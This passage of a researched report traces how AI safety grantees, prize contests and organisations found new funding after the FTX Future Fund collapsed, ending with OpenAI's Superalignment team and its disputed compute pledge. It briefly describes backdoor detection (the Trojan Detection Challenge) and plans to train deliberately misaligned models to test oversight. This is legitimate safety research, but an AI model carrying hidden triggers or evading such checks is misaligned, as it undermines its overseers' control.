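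Individual donors filled most of the gap. Lightcone Infrastructure reported a year later that it had spent a net $3.1 million in 2025 and received almost exactly that much in donations. It had also put off a $1 million interest payment on its conference campus from 2024 to 2025. Tallinn had lent the money for the property, so his patience may have mattered as much as the warning. For 2026, Lightcone needed about $2 million and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million of donations, up to $325,000. One tally for Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* stood at $1,457,155, just above the shutdown threshold.

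Others found partial replacements. The Navigation Fund, set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, committed to fund insect welfare work at the research group Rethink Priorities through 2026. The group also raised some money for its research on digital minds but got no long-term commitment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave more than $19 million in its 2024 round, above its initial target of $5 million to $15 million. One of the fund's advisers estimated that organisations working in areas Good Ventures would not fund had access to only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than others to get funding.

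Advance notice clearly helped grantees with money they had already been promised. Open Philanthropy paid its commitments, and its grantees did not have to fear claims from a bankruptcy estate. Future Fund grantees such as Kettnaker had neither protection. Karnofsky had written in 2023 that Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan when it stopped funding them.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of notice, though. The 2024 exit was small relative to the field and came when other donors were giving more, whereas the Future Fund failed as Open Philanthropy's assets were halving. Lightcone could also appeal to the very large readership of its own website. A student with a year's stipend has no such audience, and a few months' warning would probably have helped him more in finding a job than in finding a donor.

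### Could the others replace the largest funder today?

The funder bulletin quoted earlier lists what each backer gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The shares below are calculated from it.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | 72% | $1 billion | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% |
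| OpenAI Foundation | none | 0% | $250 million | 14% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% |
| All others | $29 million | 5% | $63 million | 4% |
| Total | $554 million | | $1.79 billion | |

These are estimates, and the totals count some dollars twice because Coefficient Giving has funded BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants of its own, and one fund makes grants through another's platform. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes only published grants. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year, which would be too high if a few exceptional gifts came early. For two small funds, the bulletin gives a single figure, which the table uses for both years. Leaving out these two funds would raise Coefficient's 2025 share to 74% and barely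 change its 2026 share.

Coefficient's share in 2025 was higher than the 62% Open Philanthropy held among the four main charitable funds in 2022, when the Future Fund was still making grants. If the forecasts for 2026 hold, Coefficient's share will fall below 62%, mostly because of Longview's donors and the OpenAI Foundation. Excluding the foundation, its expected share is 65%. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so it may be a poor substitute funder for alignment researchers who need independence from the companies.

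The three remaining charitable funds would have had to increase their spending by 38% to replace the Future Fund's $32 million in 2022, but the largest of them paused instead. Everyone else would have to raise their expected spending of $793 million by 126% to replace Coefficient in 2026. A 38% increase would cover about $300 million of Coefficient's $1 billion. They could more easily absorb a partial exit like the one in 2024. A 10% cut by Coefficient would be $100 million, or 13% of the others' expected spending.

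In June 2024 Berger called this reliance on one funder a structural risk. New donors have arrived quickly since then. In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which expects to grant $20 million that year. Its first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz, whose donation partly reverses his earlier exit.

New donors would still need staff to give out the money. Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety grants, while all the other funders in the bulletin have about 39 combined. Coefficient also finds most of its grantees through its own research, so a replacement would first have to identify them.

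## Prize competitions that lost their sponsor

A new funder can take over a prize more easily than a grant because the rules are public, entrants come forward on their own, and no money is due until judges choose the winners. The Future Fund had made testing prizes a priority for the second half of 2022. Two contests it sponsored, one for essays and one for examples of language models failing, found a new sponsor within months. In both, the advertised maximum fell steeply, but the amount winners could realistically expect hardly changed.

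### What the AI Worldview Prize offered

On 23 September 2022 the fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for essays that changed its mind about AI. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) listed the fund's probabilities for three propositions and the changes in them that would earn the largest prizes. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

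| Proposition | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's own, and he described them as fair betting odds. Entrants had until 23 December to publish new work that would change these probabilities. The fund's staff judged the entries, but a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, could award prizes to entries that the staff had wrongly passed over. The fund also offered $200,000 for an essay that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and another $200,000 for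 the best critique of the fund's position.

The prizes were large partly because the fund was about to base hundreds of millions of dollars of grants on these beliefs. The fund also wanted to test a common complaint that experts could easily explain what was wrong with worries about advanced AI but didn't bother to, and a $1.5 million prize might persuade them to do it.

After the collapse, Beckstead added a note in a personal capacity saying it was "very unlikely that these prizes will be paid out". On 21 November, eleven days after the fund's team resigned, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement with a smaller prize pool, different judges and new criteria. Work published since 23 September was eligible, and Beckstead advised entrants to save their work and submit it to the new contest. Open Philanthropy's contest opened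 in March 2023, closed on 31 May and drew 135 entries.

### $1.5 million against $225,000

Open Philanthropy paid its six winners $225,000 in total. Set against $1.5 million, that looks like a cut of 85%, but $1.5 million was the price of a change of mind that might never have happened. The Future Fund had guaranteed only $50,000 each for the three most informative essays and $15,000 each for the next three to ten. If it had awarded no larger prize and stopped at six winners, the two contests would have paid:

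| Place | Future Fund, guaranteed minimum | Open Philanthropy, paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | $50,000 each | $50,000 each |
| 3rd | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| 4th | $15,000 | $37,500 |
| 5th and 6th | $15,000 each | $25,000 each |
| Total | $195,000 | $225,000 |

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the Future Fund could have paid more than its minimum. Its largest prizes would probably have gone unclaimed. When a reader asked, after the winners were named, how far the essays had changed minds at Open Philanthropy, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, answered that he wouldn't read them as having moved the judges' views very much. The $200,000 prizes were easier to win, and one or two of those would have doubled or tripled the Future Fund's total. A $1.5 million prize might also have drawn better essays, or the dismissive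 experts the fund hoped to hear from. Open Philanthropy's contest couldn't test that, since its top prize was $50,000.

For a typical entrant, neither contest paid much. Open Philanthropy's money came to about $1,700 per entry.

### What the entrants did

By 13 November 2022, Jordan Arel had spent a couple of weeks on research for the prize and planned to spend five more. In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?*, Arel (2022) asked how likely another funder was to step in, so that he could plan. An average return of $1,700 for seven weeks' work is about $240 a week, so whether it made sense for him to continue depended heavily on how good he thought his essay would be. Open Philanthropy's announcement eight days later pleased him, but he wanted to know the new judging criteria before deciding whether to continue the same line of research.

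Geoffrey Miller, who was also drafting an essay, replied to Arel that the $1.5 million had always seemed unlikely to be awarded. He suggested that a new sponsor spend about $1 million on thirteen smaller prizes, from $50,000 to $250,000. Open Philanthropy also chose smaller prizes, but offered less than a quarter of that amount in total. Miller published an essay for its contest on the closing day but didn't win a prize. In October 2023 he was still refining the argument and asked the judges for comments.

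On 11 November, the day of the bankruptcy filing, David Johnston posted his unfinished notes as *How likely are malign priors over objectives?*, explaining that he presumed the competition was off and that he "can't justify spending more time on it". He had published a complete essay for the prize five days earlier.

The dated list of posts in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022) gives a rough idea of how common each reaction was. Sixteen finished essays were posted in the seven weeks before the collapse, five of them by one person. Only three followed in the six weeks between the collapse and the original deadline, when a contest would normally receive most of its entries. Some of that drop doesn't reflect abandoned work. Once Open Philanthropy had promised a contest for the following year, entrants had little reason to hurry, and few people would label an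 essay with the name of a cancelled prize.

Several people entered their essays unchanged in the new contest. Alex Bates published his analysis of uncertainty in AI risk estimates in October 2022 for the Future Fund's prize and won $25,000 for it from Open Philanthropy a year later. Manifund, a funding platform, later listed essays by at least seven people who had posted work for the original prize, though this doesn't prove that they entered the second contest.

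### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better at a task than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which took entries from 27 June to 27 October 2022, rewarded people who found tasks on which larger models do worse. Such tasks matter for alignment because a company can't fix the fault simply by training a bigger model. According to *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)*, researchers knew of only a few candidates and kept using them to evaluate alignment techniques, so a technique might succeed on those tests and fail elsewhere.

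In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. In the last question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he happens to win. His expected result was 0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5, a loss of $46.70, so he was wrong to play. Small models get about half of these questions right, as they would by guessing. Larger models follow the accidental pattern in the examples, that winners chose well, and answer wrongly more than half the time.

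The call for entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize on LINGUIST List credited the FTX Future Fund with the prize pool of up to $250,000. Submissions closed fifteen days before FTX filed for bankruptcy, so entrants had already finished their work and could lose only the reward. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions and eleven third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded no second prize ($20,000) or grand prize ($100,000), because no task showed convincingly that the failure it tested would matter in real use.

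The prizes awarded totalled $55,000. Open Philanthropy then granted $49,500 for them to FAR AI, a non-profit research group where some of the organisers worked. This was 20% of the advertised pool but 90% of the amount awarded, and Open Philanthropy did not explain the $5,500 difference. The sponsor's failure does not seem to have made the judges less generous. They awarded four third prizes for 50 entries in the first round, which they had judged before the second closed in October, and seven for 49 entries in the second.

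McKenzie and colleagues tested the winning tasks on models from several companies, including private ones that entrants could not have tuned their tasks to. They traced the failures to four probable causes. Larger models may repeat memorised text instead of following the instructions in the prompt, imitate bad reasoning in their training data, answer an easier question that resembles the real one, or follow a misleading pattern in correct examples, as in Hindsight Neglect. On every task, people who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

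Larger models soon gave mixed results. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks. It improved on one, a set of simple algebra questions, and fell and then rose on the other six. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that on three of those six, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered every Hindsight Neglect question correctly. But McKenzie and colleagues reported that on Memo Trap, which asks for a familiar quotation with a changed ending, GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every version of the older GPT-3.

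Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do. Researchers still report that larger models do worse on some tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, 7.7% of the 1,485 tested, on which small models averaged 66% and large ones 42%. These aren't the prize's tasks, and they were chosen because small models did better on them, so the gap is less striking than it looks.

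The research direction continued after its sponsor failed, in the sense that new papers used its methods. Google's researchers were already studying the tasks in the month FTX failed, and *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) reused ten of them to follow how models' abilities change during training. The organisers had released the data free of charge, so neither team needed money from the prize. The bankruptcy also did not affect the seventeen winning entrants' co-authorship of the published paper.

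### Courses and smaller contests

By June 2022 the FTX Future Fund had awarded up to $490,000 to ML Safety Scholars, a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students. It had also awarded $50,000 for prizes in the Trojan Detection Challenge, in which entrants had to detect whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under some unknown condition, and $30,000 for the three best papers on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it, at a workshop of the computer vision conference ECCV.

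How exposed each competition was depends largely on when it took place. A summer course would have ended well before November, and ECCV took place in October. The Trojan Detection Challenge was part of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that began in late November. If the challenge's organisers hadn't yet received the $50,000, they would have owed the winners prizes just as their sponsor entered bankruptcy.

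### Whether the people stay

A prize might be worth more than its winning entries if it brings new people into a field. In a comment on Schukraft's first announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests produce much good work that entrants wouldn't have done anyway. An entrant who posts as porby offered himself as a counterexample. He had a part-time grant for AI safety and did all of that work as usual, so the week he spent on his essay for the Future Fund's prize took time from unrelated business. He thought it extremely unlikely that he would have written the essay without a financial incentive. Another commenter, Jotto, was struggling to finish a forecasting essay and intended to submit something whether or not there was prize money.

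So the prize produced at least one essay that would not otherwise exist, but neither comment shows whether anyone stayed in the field afterwards. The contest is poor evidence on this because entrants were without a sponsor, or the promise of one, for only ten days, between the bankruptcy filing and Open Philanthropy's announcement. In that time Johnston stopped, Arel hesitated, and the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn published an essay that he had probably mostly written beforehand. Anyone who carried on after 21 November may have done so for the new money.

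Later activity is visible mainly for people who post on forums. Bates wrote a second essay on AI risk in May 2023, and Miller kept working on his. But the Effective Altruism Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) lists only 19 of the 135 entries, and the people who wrote those 19 are probably more committed than the other entrants. Someone who wrote one essay, lost and returned to another job would not appear there.

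Entrants also differ from grantees in that they generally have a salary, a grant or savings already, because nobody can pay rent from a prize they may not win. This makes them look more resilient. When the Future Fund failed, entrants lost some weeks of work and a chance of winning, whereas Kettnaker lost his place at Cambridge. The entrants who continued could do so because somebody else was already paying them.

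## Organisations and university groups that had taken FTX money

Organisations had more options than a student like Kettnaker, because they could hire lawyers, delay spending and ask several donors for help. But they had also accepted far larger sums that the FTX estate might want back. FTX had given or promised about $14.5 million to five of them: the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, Ought, a mathematics group at Cornell and the survey group AI Impacts. If all of that came through the Future Fund, it was about 45% of the $32 million that McAleese counted for AI safety. FTX also paid Anthropic about $500 million, but in exchange for shares, and the estate treated that money quite differently.

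### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran some of the competitions that lost their sponsor. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to an October 2023 court motion by the FTX estate, reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The payments were made from May to September, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

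The purpose of most of the money is unclear. The summer course and the two sets of prizes that the Future Fund announced in this area were worth at most $570,000, less than 9% of the total, even if CAIS handled all of it. The estate's lawyers may not have known the purpose either, since they wanted to see any contracts as well as information about the payments. They told the court that CAIS had rejected their earlier requests, and they sought a subpoena ordering it to hand over the information.

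The subpoena did not demand repayment, but CAIS had reason to worry that a demand might follow, since any payments it received after mid-August were open to both kinds of clawback claim. Non-profit status did not prevent lawsuits. White reported in *Not just one bad apple* that the estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, several of them against political committees and non-profits. One was against One Nation, a political non-profit that had received $15.5 million. It is unclear how the inquiry into CAIS ended.

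Other donors had meanwhile given CAIS about twice what FTX had. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $13.0 million from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $9.2 million of this in two grants in 2023, one of which was probably the $4.0 million that Open Philanthropy recommended that April. The next largest donor was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for individual donors and gave $2.5 million. OpenAI's non-profit gave $333,333. CAIS probably received more than this in total, because direct gifts from individuals don't appear in other organisations' filings.

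CAIS survived and was still advertising for senior research scientists in May 2026. It relied on another dominant backer, Good Ventures, which supplied 71% of the recorded grants. If the FTX estate had demanded the full $6.5 million, it would have taken half of what all nine grantmakers gave in those two years.

### The Alignment Research Center returns its grant

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) voluntarily decided to return the $1.25 million it had received from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC explained that it believed the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly, and might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got everything back.

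ARC called the decision to return its grant particularly straightforward, because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started and had poorer prospects of raising more. In 2024 it returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus its legal and administrative expenses.

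In November 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded ARC a grant of the same size, $1.25 million over two years. It described the grant as general support that followed an earlier one in March, and did not mention FTX. The grant may therefore not have been a replacement, although the matching amount and Karnofsky's promise to protect core grantees during that month's pause could suggest that it was.

ARC's known awards for 2022 came to nearly $5 million: about $2.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $1.25 million and $265,000 from Open Philanthropy, and $1.25 million from FTX. If Open Philanthropy would have made its November grant anyway, ARC lost a quarter of its money for the year when FTX collapsed. If that grant was meant to replace the FTX money, ARC lost only some staff time, and whoever Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded bore the loss.

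ARC's theoretical research continued, as did the work of its evaluations team, which tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. The team received $325,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 and then became a separate non-profit, METR. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR's revenue in 2024 was $13.6 million, eleven times the FTX grant, nearly all from contributions. METR spent $8.2 million that year and ended it with $5.4 million, enough for about eight more months at the same rate. This growth owes more to the rising popularity of evaluations than to any effort to rescue groups that had lost FTX money.

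### Ought and Elicit

The non-profit Ought won $5 million for Elicit, a tool that helped people search and summarise research papers. The alignment argument for funding it was that someone who sees only an AI system's final answer may not be able to tell a correct one from one that merely sounds right, and that this problem gets worse as systems take on questions people can't answer themselves. If the system works through steps that people understand, such as finding the relevant studies, extracting each result and combining them, a person can inspect each step. The FTX Future Fund described the purpose as scaling up human supervision through such "process-based systems".

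It is unclear how much of the $5 million Ought received or had to return. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists Ought among the organisations the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported but gives no date, so that support may have come before FTX's. In 2023 Elicit left Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company that can sell shares and make a profit but whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose.

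This gave Elicit two sources of money that a non-profit grantee lacks: investors, and customers who pay for the tool. The collapse may have hastened the change, but a product that researchers already used could well have become a company anyway. The people and the software found new backing, but it is harder to judge what happened to the research on supervision. A company has to improve whatever its customers pay for. Customers may value a literature search that shows its steps because the citations are easier to check, and in that case showing the steps serves both the commercial and alignment aims. They have much less reason to pay for experiments on whether step-by-step checking would still work on systems more capable than people.

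Work on supervising each step of a model's reasoning would probably have survived even if Ought had closed, because researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have trained models with this kind of feedback.

### A professor's group and a survey

Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, won $1.5 million in the Future Fund's open call to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators, roughly 30% of what the open call awarded for AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $342,645 for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety, 23% of the FTX sum. It did not say whether the grant was meant to replace the FTX money.

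The difference between $1.5 million and $342,645 mostly affects how many people Levine could hire. If a doctoral student costs a group $80,000 a year, including fees, the larger amount pays for almost 19 student-years and the smaller for about four. Levine could keep thinking about alignment in either case. The students who would have joined him never started, so they can't be traced.

Cornell also differed from ARC in that university administrators, rather than the researcher, would normally decide what to do with the money. Pollard and Randles (2023) reported that Stanford University would return all its gifts from FTX and related entities, which the estate put at $5.5 million. A rich university can easily afford to do this and has a reputation to protect, but a research group may lose its budget, whatever the professor prefers. It is unclear whether Cornell received the $1.5 million or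 returned any of it.

AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop, was in a much easier position because it had already collected its data when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund had awarded it up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and to analyse and publish the answers. It surveyed machine learning researchers between June and August that year. The collapse could still have delayed publication or forced AI Impacts to repay money.

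In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted AI Impacts $341,000, about a third more than the Future Fund's maximum. Late that year AI Impacts ran another round of its survey, with more than 2,700 respondents compared with about 740 in 2022. A survey can move from one funder to another fairly easily because the questionnaire is already written, each round is a separate expense, and a year's gap between rounds does little harm. Levine would have had more trouble dividing his work this way, because a doctoral student needs several years of support.

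### Anthropic sold shares

In December 2022, *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* reported, citing the New York Times, that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, leaving about $30 million for all the others. The article warned that recipients might have to return much of the money. Anthropic did not have to return its $500 million, because FTX had used it to buy part of the company.

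Suppose that FTX gave $1 million to a non-profit, paid $1 million for shares in a start-up, and then went bankrupt. The non-profit has already spent its million on salaries, and the start-up has spent its million too. The bankruptcy estate has at most a legal claim against the non-profit, which may have no money left. But the estate still owns the start-up's shares and can sell them to another investor. The start-up pays nothing, and its staff may notice no change except a new shareholder.

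FTX bought its Anthropic shares within the two-year period for fraudulent transfer claims, so timing did not protect Anthropic. But FTX had received shares in exchange, so its bankruptcy estate would have had trouble arguing that FTX got too little for its money. The estate also had no reason to want the $500 million back once the shares were worth more than that.

According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX bought its stake of about 7.8% in Anthropic in 2021. The bankruptcy court approved the sale of the stake in early 2024, after the estate reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected. By then Anthropic had other backers. Amazon had agreed to invest up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion, together up to twelve times FTX's investment.

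The FTX estate first sold most of its Anthropic shares for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer was a company tied to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi government's investment fund, which bought nearly $500 million worth. The trading firm Jane Street bought nearly $100 million worth, and funds managed by Fidelity more than $44 million. The estate later sold the last 15 million shares for about $30 each, or more than $450 million in total, according to Haqshanas's *FTX Estate Sells Off Remaining Anthropic Holdings Amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

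The sales brought in more than $1.33 billion in total, over two and a half times what FTX had paid, and Anthropic itself repaid nothing. The total was about nineteen times the $70 million that the estate had collected from non-profits by the spring of 2024.

A company that sells shares is still exposed if its investors fail. It loses any further money it expected from them, and it may have little choice about who buys their stake. Anthropic, which presents itself as focused on safety, gained a government-linked fund as a shareholder partly because a cryptocurrency exchange had failed. Non-profits such as ARC can't raise money this way because they have no shares to sell. The Future Fund also made investments, including $1 million in Manifold Markets, a prediction site that uses play money, but only a company with some prospect of profit can offer that kind of deal.

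### Which recipients found new money, and why

| Recipient | FTX money | Later backers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | mainly Good Ventures, $9.2 million in 2023 | migrated |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million, returned in 2024 | Open Philanthropy, $1.25 million; Survival and Flourishing Fund | migrated, with little disruption |
| Ought | $5 million for Elicit | investors and customers of the new company | the product migrated; the supervision research is uncertain |
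| Levine's group at Cornell | $1.5 million | Open Philanthropy, $342,645 | migrated in part |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, $341,000 | migrated |
| Anthropic | about $500 million, for shares | Amazon, Google and other investors | migrated |

None of the six clearly stalled, and none clearly continued its work without a new backer. All six had large or prominent awards, so their outcomes aren't evidence that organisations generally came through the collapse well.

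Whether FTX gave a grant or bought shares explains who faced a demand for repayment. Anthropic, the only recipient that sold shares, faced none, while ARC repaid its grant by choice and CAIS had to deal with the estate's lawyers. The form of funding doesn't explain well who continued, because ARC, CAIS and AI Impacts all had grants and all kept working. Anthropic was also by far the richest recipient, with two of the world's largest companies ready to invest. Even if FTX had given it the $500 million as a grant, new investors could probably have paid for a settlement.

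ARC hadn't spent its FTX grant, so it could return the money without going into debt. But it couldn't use that money to pay salaries while it waited, so the grant didn't work as an ordinary reserve, and ARC's running costs still depended on other donors. CAIS, a young organisation that had taken five times as much from FTX, continued without any sign of large reserves.

Access to other donors is the explanation that best fits the outcomes. ARC had several donors before the collapse and lost the least. Levine's one known replacement donor covered less than a quarter of his award, and his group's expansion is the one the collapse most plausibly cut short. The explanation is partly circular, because migrating means finding a new backer. A fairer test would count only the donors each recipient had before November 2022. ARC's case supports the explanation on that test, but too little is known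 about the other recipients' earlier donors to settle it.

The donors may also have chosen the recipients that would have done well anyway. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund already knew the field and could quickly judge a group like ARC, but not the newcomers whom Future Fund regrantors had found. By McAleese's count, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's spending on AI safety rose from about $7 million in 2022 to about $30 million in 2023, which helped the groups it knew. Open Philanthropy's fell from about $73 million to $46 million, although its multi-year grants make annual totals uneven.

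Organisations probably also benefited from the size of their awards, because large awards took up less of Open Philanthropy's scarce staff time per dollar. Good Ventures' grants to CAIS and Open Philanthropy's to ARC and Levine total $10.8 million, about fourteen times the $753,162 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the career transitions of individual Future Fund grantees. Much of the $10.8 million may have had nothing to do with FTX.

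## OpenAI's Superalignment team: the compute promise and where its members went

On 5 July 2023, eight months after the Future Fund closed, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Its members were employees and did not depend on grants, but they relied on OpenAI for chips and access to unreleased models.

### What OpenAI announced

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave the team four years to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive within the decade. Developers train chat models partly by having people judge their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI expected this method to fail for a system much smarter than its judges.

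The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to run that research at scale. To make sure it could trust such a system, the team intended to use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, and to study how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the models, and train some models to be misaligned on purpose to check that its tests caught them. Much of this requires training large models or running them many times, so the team needed compute at least as much as staff.

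OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said most of the previous alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other staff continued to work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, and on misuse and bias.

### Twenty per cent of what?

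OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said at the time that this was "not a small amount".

OpenAI did not explain whether "secured" in its pledge covered only the chips it was already using or also chips it had contracted to receive later, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. Most people thought the compute was pledged to the team, but OpenAI had dedicated it to solving superalignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted chips that other teams used. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include everything the company would acquire until 2027.

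The team had no better information about how the 20% would be calculated. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work, one of whom said that nobody had set clear metrics for it. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute, uses them in the first year, and then triples its total every year. A fifth of the original 100 is 20 units, so the alignment team gets 5 units a year if they are spread evenly over four years.

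| Year | Company's total | Alignment team | Team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The company would literally be keeping its promise while the team's share shrank to almost nothing. If the company gave the team 20 units every year, the team would get 80 units, or 2% of the 4,000. If it gave the team a fifth of each year's total, the team would get 800 units, forty times as many as under the even spread. Someone who saw only "20% of its computing power" in a headline would probably have expected 800 units.

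The example also weakens one of the charges against OpenAI. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But OpenAI dissolved the team after ten and a half months, when it would have been due only a little over 4 of the 100 units under the even spread. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have owed the team hardly anything by then.

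According to Kahn, OpenAI gave the team compute through its regular budget, which managers reassess every quarter, and the team received far less than the pledge implied. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely rejected the team's requests, that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

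So nobody was separately tracking how much of the 20% the team had used. The promise covered four years, but the team had to compete with the company's other needs for compute every three months. Refusals alone don't prove that OpenAI singled the team out, since chips were scarce throughout the industry and Kahn does not report how often OpenAI refused other teams. But the team was asking for more while well below its ceiling, so it was at least not failing to use what it had.

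Leike's public account agrees with this. He wrote that for months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made the research increasingly hard. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. The size of the shortfall is therefore unknown, but Leike, a leader of the team, and several other people independently described a shortage.

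### From the boardroom dispute to the dissolution

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted to dismiss him and gave him the news. When the staff rebelled, Sutskever wrote that he regretted taking part. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever stayed on the payroll for six more months but never returned to work, according to Kahn's sources, who denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely. He had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the dispute, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, Sutskever's absence worsened the shortage but did not cause it.

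The team kept working and in December published its best-known paper, on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. OpenAI also announced the grants to outside researchers that month.

Members of the team began leaving before its leaders did. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two of its researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner disputed this and said he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for comment. He had also been on the Future Fund's staff, so he had left both backers within eighteen months. Two of OpenAI's governance staff left at around the same time: Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that month, and Cullen O'Keefe.

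Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May, and on Friday he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its "core priorities" until they "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, 22% of the way through its four years, and moving them to other jobs in the company.

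### OpenAI's explanation and the critics' answer

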